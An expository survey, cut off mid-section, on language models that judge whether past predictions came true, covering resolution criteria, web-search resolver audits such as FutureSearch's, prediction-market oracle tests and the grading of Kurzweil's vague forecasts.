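# Language models as judges of whether past predictions came true

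## What it means to resolve a past prediction

Resolving a prediction means deciding, once its time has come, whether it came true. Forecasting websites and prediction markets have staff who do this. Language models with access to a search engine can now do it too, by looking up what happened and returning a verdict. A precise question, such as whether Brent crude oil will top $140 a barrel before May 2022, leaves little room for dispute. Much of what public figures say about the future is far vaguer, so the judge, whether a person or a model, has to make several choices before weighing any evidence.

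Suppose someone wrote in 2023 that "AI will soon transform mathematics". Whether that had come true by December 2026 depends on what "transform" means. If it means that machines help settle famous questions, the prediction came true. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems that were solved within a few months by AI systems or by people relying heavily on them. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models. But "transform" could equally refer to how mathematicians work and make a living. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that AI is already transforming research, but they expect the "profound change" in their profession to come over the next months and years. Under that meaning, a judge might call the prediction half fulfilled.

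Each meaning calls for different evidence. For the pace of discovery, a reader could use *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which rates an acceleration in mathematics as likely but hard to benchmark. It reports that submissions to the preprint server arXiv doubled in some areas in under a year, but that the value of the extra papers is difficult to quantify. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) may be more useful to a reader interested in working life, since it surveyed graduate students and postdocs about how AI had affected their research.

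"Soon" also needs a date. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) puts the tipping point in the summer of 2025, when AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* answered "It depends", at a time when language models had helped with only "minor longstanding problems". The verdict therefore depends partly on when the judge gives it and on when the author wrote the prediction, since three years may count as "soon" but thirty would not.

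The prediction would have been even harder to resolve if the author had written that AI "might" transform mathematics, because no outcome could have proved it wrong. People also interpret such hedges very differently. Slides by the psychologist Philip Tetlock (Tetlock (2016), *How Much Better Can We Get*) list the probabilities that people attach to common phrases, which range from 9% to 64% for "it might happen" and from 22% to 89% for "a real possibility".

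Resolving a prediction also requires choosing who decides whether it came true. A number theorist, an AI company and the author of the prediction could disagree about the same events, and the author has an interest in the answer.

### Criteria, annulment and abstention

Forecasting platforms attach resolution criteria to each question in advance. These written rules are meant to settle what counts as the event happening, by when, and according to which sources. The resolution is a judge's decision under those rules. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people give probabilities for future events, describes its criteria as "akin to a legal contract" because forecasters agree to have their accuracy scored under them. Its example of a bad question is "When will the United States collapse?" It prefers to ask what score the country will get in the Freedom in the World report for 2050.

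The better question differs from the original, because a country might do badly on the index without collapsing. Even a precise prediction can still be ambiguous. Someone who predicts that "an AI system will prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2027" might never have considered whether a proof by a mathematician working with AI models would count.

To annul a question is to rule that it has no proper yes-or-no answer and should not count towards anyone's score. Metaculus splits such questions into two categories. Its administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous if it is sound but nobody can establish what happened, perhaps because reports conflict. They annul it only if the facts are clear and the question itself is at fault. Other researchers use "annulled" for both categories. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues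 (2026) built a system of web-searching models to resolve questions, and they counted as annulled a question that had lost its data source because of a US government shutdown.

A judge abstains when it declines to give a verdict because the evidence is too thin or it is too early to tell. Better evidence or more time may allow a verdict later, but neither will fix a badly written question. FactCheckNI's *Process*, the rulebook of a fact-checking organisation in Northern Ireland, has a similar pair of ratings: "unsubstantiated" for claims with insufficient information, and "it's complicated" for claims too open to interpretation for any other rating to fit.

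To test a judge, researchers compare its verdict on each case with a reference verdict, which may come from an expert who investigates by hand or from a platform's official resolution. Reference verdicts can be wrong too. Metaculus, for example, sometimes re-resolves questions after discovering a mistake.

### Forecasting, fact-checking and judging foresight

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) defines resolution as determining whether a past event occurred, given the evidence and the criteria, and places it closer to fact verification than to forecasting. A forecaster gives a probability for something still unknown, and one outcome rarely shows whether that probability was good. Even under perfect calibration, about 30% of events given a probability of 0.7 fail to happen, as Xu et al. (2026) note in *LLM-based Agents for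 Forecasting and Prediction*.

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) divides fact-checking into three stages: picking out claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, and verifying each claim against it. Retrieval and verification apply to resolving predictions with little change, but the first stage does not, because fact-checkers turn predictions away. FactCheckNI accepts only claims about past or present actions, and Haas, in *RJI Student Innovation Fellow finds fact checking trickier than anticipated*, summed up the practice of three American fact-checking organisations in 2018 as "Opinions don't work. Neither do predictions." In *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018), the British charity Full Fact also puts predictions in a separate category from claims about quantities in the past or present.

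Once its deadline passes, a prediction becomes a claim about the past, but its words often fit events poorly because its author chose them without knowing which distinctions would matter. A statement about last year's unemployment figures doesn't have this problem. A fact-checker can also skip a vague claim and choose a clearer one. If someone grading a pundit's predictions does the same, the grades will cover only the clearest predictions, which may differ from the rest.

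Resolving a prediction determines whether it came true, not whether it was a good call. A person can be right by luck, or right about something that everyone expected. *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far*, a post on the forum LessWrong that grades a scenario of AI progress, scores correctness and quality separately. Each prediction gets 0 to 2 points for correctness, and those points are multiplied by a difficulty rating from 1 to 5 to give a "smartness" score. The scenario averaged 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 for smartness.

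### What a language model with web search does

A language model learns from a large amount of text to continue a passage with likely words, and further training teaches it to follow instructions. When someone asks it whether a prediction came true, it can answer from what it learned in training. The training data contain little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. A model with a cutoff in early 2025 did not learn the result of an election held that autumn, but it may still produce a fluent answer about the winner.

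Web search can supply information the model lacks. The model writes a query, software sends it to a search engine and adds the text of the results to the model's input, and the model then either searches again or gives its verdict. Kota used a simpler setup to compare models on equal terms. He ran one search per question, kept up to ten documents published no later than a day after the market's resolution date, and gave every model the same set. A resolver is the full system of models, instructions, search tools and any rule for combining votes.

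Kota also tested only markets that closed on or after 1 May 2025, a date he chose to fall after the models' training cutoffs, so the models had to rely on the documents more than on memory. Someone grading old predictions can't do this. If a claim made in 2015 was about the year 2020, for example, the training data of any current model extends well past that year.

### Three uses, and the price of a wrong verdict

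Researchers need verdicts, first of all, to score and train AI forecasters. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not. The squared gaps are 0.04 and 0.09, and the score is 0.065. If the judge wrongly decides that the first event never happened, its squared gap rises to 0.64 and the score to 0.365, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. (Some older work adds up the gaps for "yes" and "no" and so reports figures twice as large. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives 0.32 for a forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time;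 on the scale used here that is 0.16.)

Wrong verdicts hurt forecasters who were confident and right the most. If the first event were judged wrongly, the gap for a rival who gave it only 60% would grow from 0.16 to 0.36, and the rival would overtake the better forecaster on that question. Real scores are close enough for such errors to matter. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported average scores of 0.101 for the best model on their benchmark and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. One error as large as the better forecaster's in every thirty questions would shift an average by 0.02, the difference between those two scores.

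When a model is trained to forecast, the verdict becomes part of the reward. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 forecasting questions that another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had resolved. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster had given to the resolver's verdict, so a confident, correct forecast drew a heavy penalty if the verdict was wrong. They discarded cases that the resolver could not settle with high confidence, and they argue that the remaining errors amount to noise because the resolver never saw the forecasts.

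The result partly supports them. On 293 separate questions that people had written for Metaculus, training cut the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. But noise is harmless on average only if it isn't systematic. If a resolver tended to answer "no" whenever press coverage was thin, the forecaster would learn to give low probabilities to poorly reported events. Turtel and colleagues concede that automated resolution may introduce biases.

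Prediction markets are the second use, and a wrong verdict there costs traders money. In the common design that Kota describes, a contract pays $1 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. If the event occurs, a trader who bought 100 contracts at 60 cents each should gain $40, but a wrong "no" makes the trader lose $60 to whoever took the other side. A judge who follows the rules can still cause such losses. According to a comment in *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a debt contract on the American exchange Kalshi cost many traders money because its criteria did not match its headline question. Users of Polymarket, another large market, also dispute verdicts.

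The third use is grading the track records of people and publications, where a wrong verdict can damage a reputation unfairly or give someone one they haven't earned. The State of AI Report, an investor's annual survey of the field, ends each issue with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. From 2018 to 2025, its authors counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Giving half credit matters more for the latest ten predictions, where two hits, five partial hits and three misses yield 20% without it and 45% with it. The authors grade their own predictions, and they tell readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion.

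They also hold their predictions to strict deadlines. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. They marked this as a miss, although by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. They had set the one-year deadline themselves, whereas most people whose old remarks are graded never agreed to any criteria. One project, for example, used a language model to grade decade-old discussions by commenters on the technology forum Hacker News.

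### Accuracy without an agreed answer

Calling a model's verdict wrong assumes that there is a right one. Kota measures a model's accuracy as the share of its verdicts that match Kalshi's own decisions. For precise questions, those decisions are a fair stand-in for the truth, partly because platforms keep difficult cases out. According to Metaculus' *Question writing*, the platform normally rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. A prediction like "AI will soon transform mathematics" would very likely be rejected, so a model's high score on accepted questions is weak evidence of how well it would judge such a prediction.

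Two careful people can reach opposite verdicts on a vague claim without either making a mistake. The same problem arises in other kinds of judging. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a rater who must pick yes or no cannot record that both answers seemed reasonable. Two raters who see the same ambiguity may therefore choose differently, and so may a model. In their experiment, five commercial models rated the toxicity of online comments. A standard validation method, which measures agreement with a single human label per comment, selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several right answers.

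He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, call the belief in one correct pooled label the "ground-truth illusion". The data they re-examined included 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to code changes, which six people had each rated from 0 to 4. On nearly half of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least two points. The language model GPT-4 seemed to judge how well these contested messages explained a change better than the human raters did, but it was compared with the panel's median, which evens out individual quirks, while the humans were compared with one another. When He and colleagues compared each human with the median of the other five, GPT-4's advantage shrank, and across all the messages it did worse than the humans.

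Neither experiment involved predictions, so the size of the effects may differ for them, but the flaw in the measurement still applies. Suppose ten mathematicians grade the 2023 sentence and split six to four. A model that gives the same grade as the six is counted as accurate and one that gives the same grade as the four is not, even though neither has got a fact wrong. It would be fairer to compare both models with how often any one mathematician agrees with the other nine.

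## How a language-model resolver works and how often it is right

Precisely worded questions are best for comparing a model's verdicts with a careful person's, and the most detailed test of a resolver used only such questions. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch wanted a large set of questions for scoring AI forecasters, so they had language models write the questions in autumn 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. An expert then checked a sample of the verdicts and found that about one in twenty was wrong.

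### Writing questions that a model can resolve

The process began with 2,000 news articles and 500 notes on the future revenue of large American companies. A web-searching model read each text and proposed one to seven questions about the coming months. Another model turned each proposal into a precise question with resolution criteria, which produced 14,073 candidate questions.

More models then vetted the candidate questions. One rated each question's overall quality and another checked it for ambiguity, both on a scale of "bad", "meh", "good" and "great", and the team kept only questions that both rated "great". A third model judged whether an automated web researcher of the same kind could resolve the question, which had to get the top answer, "very certainly yes". After the team also removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, or about one in nine.

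One of the questions was whether the number of US measles cases reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would reach 2,000 by 31 December 2025. The team had asked for questions that would resolve between mid-October and the end of December, and the resolver ran in the second half of January, when most of the evidence was still recent.

Outside forecasting experts reviewed 149 of the questions that got through and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise unlikely to resolve properly.

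### Three agents and a tiebreaker

The resolver first runs three copies of an agent, a web-searching program built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Two copies get the same instructions and the third gets a different version. If all three agree, the resolver uses their answer. Otherwise, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 examines the question to settle the disagreement.

In their published prompt, Bosse and colleagues first ask the agent for a verdict of true or false. They tell it to be "extremely literal" about the resolution criteria, which override any reasonable interpretation of the question. In the measles example, a newspaper's tally of 2,050 cases would not justify a "yes" if the CDC's count was 1,980. The agent must also try hard to find the source named in the criteria, and not stop at a search-result snippet that suggests an answer.

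Next, the agent has to write an argument for its verdict that should convince even someone who has just lost money betting on the question and is looking for a loophole. It must include the links and the exact search queries so that a person can repeat the work. The agent then has to imagine that it made one subtle mistake, list the weaknesses in its argument, and give any reasons why the question might need to be annulled. According to the prompt, its score will depend partly on how easily a reader could spot an error.

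These records make a verdict much easier to audit. If an agent returns only "no", a human checker has to redo the research, but a list of searches and links shows whether the agent opened the CDC's page. When FutureSearch released a cleaned version of the question set, it included a written explanation with citations for each resolution.

The prompt handles annulment awkwardly, though, because the verdict can only be true or false and the agent is supposed to mention grounds for annulment under "weaknesses". Bosse and colleagues used slightly modified versions of the prompt, at least one of which must have allowed annulment, because the system annulled a few questions.

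### Where the agents disagreed

Of the 1,499 questions, 436 resolved "yes" (29.1%), 1,058 resolved "no" (70.6%) and 5 were annulled (0.3%). The three Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%.

Some of that disagreement was random. The two copies with identical instructions gave different answers on 70 questions, or about one in twenty. Each of them disagreed with the third copy, whose instructions were worded differently, on about 100 questions. Rewording the instructions therefore added some disagreement, but less than chance variation between runs did.

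When the Gemini agents disagreed but had a majority answer, Opus 4.5 chose that answer 74% of the time. It did not review the other 1,368 questions, on which all three copies of the same Gemini model agreed, so any mistake all three made went uncorrected.

Opus 4.5 made all five annulments, and the Gemini agents alone would have made none. But the expert who checked a sample thought 3 questions in 100 needed annulment, which would be about 45 in the full set.

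Bosse and colleagues blame Gemini's handling of sources, since it tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source behind them. In all three cases that the expert annulled, the required data were unavailable, and in two of them the permitted sources did not publish the figure at all. A judge can discover this only by checking those sources. If the CDC had stopped publishing its measles count, an agent that used a newspaper's tally would still have had a number to compare with 2,000, so it would have seen no reason to annul the question.

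The true-or-false format may also have discouraged annulment, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.5 annulled questions under similar instructions. The comparison slightly favors Opus 4.5, which saw only the contested questions, and those were probably more likely to be faulty. Still, FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, a shorter account of the study, also describes Opus 4.5 as more resourceful in its research, for example in looking up archived copies of web pages. Better instructions might not have closed the gap, because Gemini 3 Pro often failed to follow the ones it had.

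### An audit of 100 verdicts

To measure accuracy, Bosse and colleagues paid an expert forecaster to resolve 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. This took 13 minutes per question on average, even with some help from AI. At that pace, the full set would have taken about 325 hours.

The expert disagreed with the resolver on four questions. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and two questions should have been annulled. The resolver was therefore right on 95 of the 97 questions that had a proper answer (98%), but it annulled only one of the three that didn't.

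Four errors in 100 would suggest an error rate of 4%, but the paper reports 4.9%. The difference comes from a standard Bayesian calculation. It starts from a uniform prior, meaning that before the audit it treats every error rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely. Observing 4 errors and 96 correct verdicts turns this into a distribution known as Beta(5, 97), with a mean of

(4 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 5/102 ≈ 4.9%

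The prior has the same effect on the mean as adding one error and one correct verdict to the sample. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, or about 24 to 147 wrong verdicts across 1,499 questions.

The interval accounts for luck in which 100 questions the expert checked, but it assumes that the expert's verdicts were all correct. The expert had AI assistance and could therefore have made some of the same mistakes as the agents.

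A small sample also weakens Bosse and colleagues' claim that their system writes clear questions more reliably than Metaculus does. They estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulment, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. But the interval around their estimate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the true rate could be as high as that of Metaculus.

Some of the same researchers later removed 82 questions from the set because of mismatched dates, ambiguous criteria, a risk of incorrect resolution or an outcome that someone could have known in advance (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*). They chose cautious filters, so most of the verdicts on the removed questions may well have been right. The remaining set has 385 questions that resolved "yes" and 1,027 that resolved "no". Unless some verdicts also changed, the team dropped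 12% of the "yes" questions but only 3% of the "no" questions. One possible reason is that some of the events had already happened when the models wrote the questions.

### A resolver that always says "no"

About 70% of the questions resolved "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have been right that often. This makes the resolver's 95% accuracy less impressive than it sounds. Still, its error rate was 5%, compared with about 30% for the program, so it avoided roughly five of every six mistakes the program would have made.

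More of the questions resolved "no" than "yes", partly because of how the models wrote them. Many asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months. Bosse and colleagues observe that the answer to these was almost always "no", because governments and similar bodies move slowly.

The resolver's error rate on other predictions will depend partly on how many of the events happened. On a set like this one, where most of the events didn't happen, an agent that finds no evidence and answers "no" will usually be right, even if its search was poor. Suppose a resolver misses 10% of the events that happened and wrongly confirms 2% of those that didn't. If 29% of the events happened, it will be wrong on 4.3% of the questions. If 60% happened, the same resolver will be wrong on 6.8%. The audit found only one mistake of each kind, far too few to estimate the two rates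 separately.

### Tests on prediction markets

Two companies that supply data to blockchain applications have tested resolvers on Polymarket. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025), from Chainlink Labs, describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 1,660 outcomes. The system rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected the full text of relevant web pages, and then had the model reason to a verdict. Its verdicts matched Polymarket's 89.3% of the time.

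The system was 99.7% accurate on sports questions, but only 85.0% accurate on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. A football match ends at a definite time and has an official score, while political developments often drag on and the web pages about them mix old and new information. The system also had trouble with questions that required counting, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency, more than three times in March. Journalists rarely publish such counts.

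The overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. If sports, cryptocurrency and politics were the only categories, about a third of the outcomes were sports results, and the system would have scored about 85% without them. Vass and colleagues don't report how many outcomes were "no", so we can't tell how much better their system did than a program that always answers "no".

The other company, UMA, runs the process that settles Polymarket's markets. Someone proposes an answer, and it becomes final if nobody disputes it. In 2025 UMA built the Optimistic Truth Bot, or OOTruthBot, to propose answers, though at first the bot only published its answers alongside those of human proposers. For sports scores and asset prices, the bot writes a short program that fetches the figure from a data service. For most other questions it uses Perplexity, an AI search tool. A separate component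 checks each answer and can send it back for another attempt.

Published figures for the bot's accuracy vary widely. Kota puts it at approximately 90%. UMA's first report, *UMA's AI Experiment* (2025), gives "upwards of 90%" in the summary, about 78% for all of the more than 3,000 markets, and 95% for markets that resolved to a plain "yes" or "no". An earlier prototype was right only about 60% of the time, according to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025).

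The gap between 78% and 95% comes mostly from abstention. Besides "yes" and "no", the bot can answer "50-50" or "too early", and its designers made it abstain when the evidence was weak. The 95% figure excludes the early and ambiguous cases. For overall accuracy to fall to 78%, those cases would have to make up at least 18% of the total, even if the bot got all of them wrong. A user who wanted 95% accuracy would have had no verdict in many cases.

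As in the Chainlink test, accuracy varied widely by type of question. The bot was right on 99.3% of sports and asset-price markets. On "mention markets", where traders bet on how often a speaker will say a particular word, it was right 72% of the time, even excluding the "too early" cases. To resolve a mention market, the bot has to find a recording of the right speech, get a decent transcript and count the uses of the word.

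The bot also got help from the people it was meant to assist. *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot* (UMA, 2025) explains that the bot started work only after a human had proposed an answer, which suggested that the evidence probably existed. The bot also rejected its own answer if the market price implied at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome, and after four failed attempts it marked the market "too early". Traders' knowledge could therefore turn a wrong answer into an abstention. Someone grading a pundit's remarks from 2015 can't count on having a market price to catch such mistakes.

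Human proposers seem to do better than either system, but the usual comparison is misleading. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the accuracy of human answers as 98.2%, but in UMA's report that number is the share of human proposals that nobody disputed. An undisputed answer can still be wrong, especially in a small market that few people check.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all of these models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, and GPT-4o was already old when Bosse and colleagues ran their test. No one seems to have published tests of late-2026 models as resolvers yet. FutureSearch has run newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 2,386 resolved questions, but it scored the probabilities they gave beforehand rather than their ability to establish what had happened.

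FutureSearch's benchmark for web research comes closer to the task, with 169 research problems, carefully prepared answers and a stored set of web pages to search. In the June 2026 results, with each model on its low-effort setting, Opus 4.5 scored 0.537 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.463, which fits their behaviour as resolvers. But the later Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.5 on the same setting, at 0.514 and 0.493. The latest models may well resolve questions more accurately than the ones in the published tests, but these scores are a reason to test that rather than assume it.

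### From clear questions to vague claims

None of these accuracy figures applies to a vague claim like "AI will soon transform mathematics". Bosse and colleagues kept only questions that their models had rated as unambiguous and very certain to be resolvable by a similar model. This probably removed many of the questions that the resolver would have found difficult. Newer benchmarks select questions in much the same way. For instance, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) introduces a set of 287 questions that an automated workflow wrote to have unambiguous criteria.

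Vass and colleagues used only Polymarket questions with more than $100,000 in trading. Events that attract that much money tend to get plenty of press coverage, and the traders have good reason to want clear rules. Obscure events are harder to resolve, even when the question is precise. For example, the agents in the FutureSearch study struggled to determine whether the US government had added names to a sanctions list.

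Accuracy also seems to fall when people disagree about what a market's rules mean or what happened. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket markets in which someone had disputed a proposed answer. The models agreed with the final decision between 71% and 90% of the time. GPT-4o agreed on 78%, eleven percentage points below its score in the Chainlink test. The two studies used different search methods, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much disputes reduce accuracy. Holders of UMA's digital token made the final decisions by vote, so a model that disagreed with the vote was not necessarily wrong.

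Even disputed markets have written criteria, so the audits and benchmarks described here hardly test how well a resolver decides what a vague claim means. Telling a resolver to be extremely literal helps little when the claim contains no date, number or source. Errors of interpretation could easily outnumber errors of fact. If a resolver read 30% of claims differently from a human auditor, and half of those differences changed the verdict, the two would disagree on 15% of claims for that reason alone, which is three times the error rate in the FutureSearch audit.

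Bosse and colleagues could use questions they discarded to test how quickly agreement between an expert and the resolver falls as the wording gets looser. Their filters removed 12,574 candidate questions, some because they were dull or duplicates and others because they were ambiguous or hard to check. An expert and the resolver could each resolve a sample of the ambiguous ones. The team hasn't reported such a comparison, and it would only partly answer the question, because even the discarded questions came with resolution criteria, which a pundit's remark almost never has.

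## Charitable and literal readings of vague predictions

When a prediction has no resolution criteria, the judge has to supply them. The judge can read the prediction literally, holding the author to the exact words, dates and thresholds, or charitably, crediting the author with the most defensible meaning the words allow. This choice can affect the verdict more than what actually happened. Different graders have arrived at success rates of 86%, 42% and 30% for the predictions in one well-known book. A language model grading old predictions makes the same choice, whether or not its instructions mention it.

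### Four places where a prediction can be vague

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that personal computers in 2009 would come in many sizes and shapes and be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) marked this prediction correct. His evidence included phones in shirt pockets, iPods worn on sleeves, health monitors woven into underwear and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Another commentator had called it false.

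Readers could disagree about what the words mean. "Personal computer" might mean a machine that runs whatever programs its owner installs, or any personal device with a processor, which is how Kurzweil took it. "Embedded" might mean built into a garment or just carried in its pocket.

Kurzweil's prediction that computers would "commonly" be found in clothing and jewelry doesn't specify how common they must be. It could require that most people have such a thing, or only that nobody is surprised to see one. The date is also open to interpretation, though it looks more precise, because Kurzweil maintains that he specified his predictions by decade and not by year. A charitable judge might therefore wait until 2019. The judge also has to decide the prediction's scope, meaning the people, places and objects it covers, such as whether computers must be common in both clothing and jewelry or in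 only one of them.

Each of these four choices has two options, so there are 16 possible readings. The table gives a plausible verdict on each reading for the United States, where most adults carried a mobile phone by 2009 and smartwatches were a familiar sight by 2019.

| What must be common | 2009, either clothing or jewelry | 2009, both | 2019, either | 2019, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in computers, owned by most people | No | No | No | No |
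| Built-in computers, a familiar sight | No | No | Yes | No |
| Any worn or carried device with a processor, owned by most people | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Any worn or carried device with a processor, a familiar sight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Seven of the 16 verdicts are "yes", and changing any one of the four choices can change the verdict. For a judge who counts only built-in computers, requires them to be a familiar sight, and accepts either clothing or jewelry, moving the date from 2009 to 2019 changes the verdict from "no" to "yes" because of smartwatches. Requiring both clothing and jewelry changes it back to "no". For a judge who requires most people to own one by 2009, the verdict depends on word sense, because phones count only under the loose definition. If the judge accepts any device with a processor but requires both clothing and jewelry, the verdict depends on how common the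 devices must be.

Written rules reduce the number of possible readings of a prediction but may still leave more than one. Traders on Polymarket, for example, argued over whether Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit.

### Robust verdicts and shares of readings

A reading is admissible if a competent reader could have understood the words that way when the author published them. A verdict is robust if it holds on every admissible reading. The prediction about clothing and jewelry has no robust verdict, but some of Kurzweil's other predictions do. He expected three-dimensional lattices of nanotubes to be the dominant material for computing by 2019, which was false in any sense of "dominant" because chipmakers still used silicon. His prediction that there would be no global economic collapse by then is true on any ordinary reading.

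A judge doesn't always have to check every reading to find out whether the verdict depends on the reading. If the readings run from strict to loose, so that anything that satisfies a strict one also satisfies the looser ones, checking the strictest and the loosest is enough. A "yes" on the strictest reading holds on every other reading, and so does a "no" on the loosest. A resolver could therefore ask a model for two verdicts per claim instead of 16. This shortcut fails when neither meaning is stricter than the other, as with the two meanings of "transform mathematics".

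Reporting only robust verdicts leaves out many predictions. A record of Kurzweil's forecasts limited to such verdicts would keep the ones about nanotubes and the absence of economic collapse, but drop most of those that were neither outlandish nor safe.

A judge can instead report the share of readings on which a claim is true, which here is 7 out of 16, or 44%. This keeps every prediction in the record, but the share depends on which readings the judge admits. A judge could reasonably reject any reading on which the prediction was already true when the author made it, since the author would then have predicted nothing. Americans in 1999 were used to seeing mobile phones and digital watches, so this rule would exclude the bottom row of the table, leaving 3 true readings out of 12, or 25%. Splitting "commonly" into three thresholds instead of two would change the figure again.

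The 44% is also not the probability that Kurzweil was right, because nobody has a reason to think he was equally likely to have meant each of the 16 readings. Such a share is useful mainly when the judge publishes the list of readings with it, so that others can discard any they find silly.

### Kurzweil and his volunteer graders

Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his book. He rated 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His success rate of 86% combines the first two groups.

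The researcher Stuart Armstrong found none of the existing ratings satisfactory, so he recruited volunteers to check the predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided the same chapter of forecasts into 172 predictions, which nine people rated on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". Of their ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A separate group of volunteers, recruited through a website called Youtopia, was harsher, with 30% of ratings "true" or "weakly true" and 57% "false" or "weakly false". Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but judged his own accuracy very poorly.

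Kurzweil had already accused his critics of picking out his misses, citing one who listed five false predictions and three accurate ones out of the whole set. He also argued that a judge should give words the meaning they had when he wrote them. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, at a time when all of them had one. A critic who considered only laptops called this false. Kurzweil replied that the rest of the passage was about devices that make phone calls, access the web and give directions, so phones and music players should count. This is a good argument because it relies on text he published in advance.

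Kurzweil's argument about dates is weaker. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test, by holding a conversation that judges can't tell from a human's, before the end of 2029. Kurzweil accepts that he would lose the bet if a machine first passed in 2033. But he would still call his vision "essentially correct", because he takes Kapor to be saying that passing the test will take centuries, if it ever happens.

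An error of four years may be small in a forecast made decades ahead, when others expected nothing of the kind, but it is large in a ten-year forecast of something everyone expects eventually. Kurzweil predicted that a leading supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations per second) by 2009, and he defended this by pointing to an IBM machine due to start work in 2012. Hardly anyone doubted that supercomputers would get faster, so the date was most of what he had predicted. By contrast, the State of AI Report holds its own predictions to their one-year deadlines, on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast."

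Some of his other readings are hard to accept. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He rated this "essentially correct" after counting the printer on a person's desk, and he expected the total to rise soon because a chip with several cores could count as several computers.

But Kurzweil sometimes defends a prediction by reading it literally. When a critic rejected his forecast of displays that project images directly onto the eye, he replied that he had never said they would be common, so a few military and specialist products were enough. The literal reading is the more lenient one here, so telling a model to be "extremely literal" won't always produce strict grades.

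Besides charity, differences in knowledge and counting may help explain the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42%. Commenters on Armstrong's results noted that the volunteers might not have known about the latest gadgets, while Kurzweil might have thought them more widespread than they were. The two sides also divided the text into predictions differently, and a failed forecast that others depend on can count as one miss or as four. One commenter suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence to see how many had been missing facts and would change their ratings. The rest would probably be reading the words differently than he did.

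A smaller comparison better isolates the effect of how graders read predictions. Before recruiting anyone, Armstrong graded ten randomly chosen predictions and found five of them true to some extent. A reader who graded the same ten found only 10–20% true to some extent. The reader thought the main reason was that Armstrong gave a "weakly true" when most of a prediction held up, whereas he required every part to be basically right.

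### Arb's report on three science-fiction writers

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, by Holden Karnofsky, reports what is probably the best-documented attempt to score vague predictions in bulk. In 2022 Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics asked how well earlier thinkers had foreseen the future. He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

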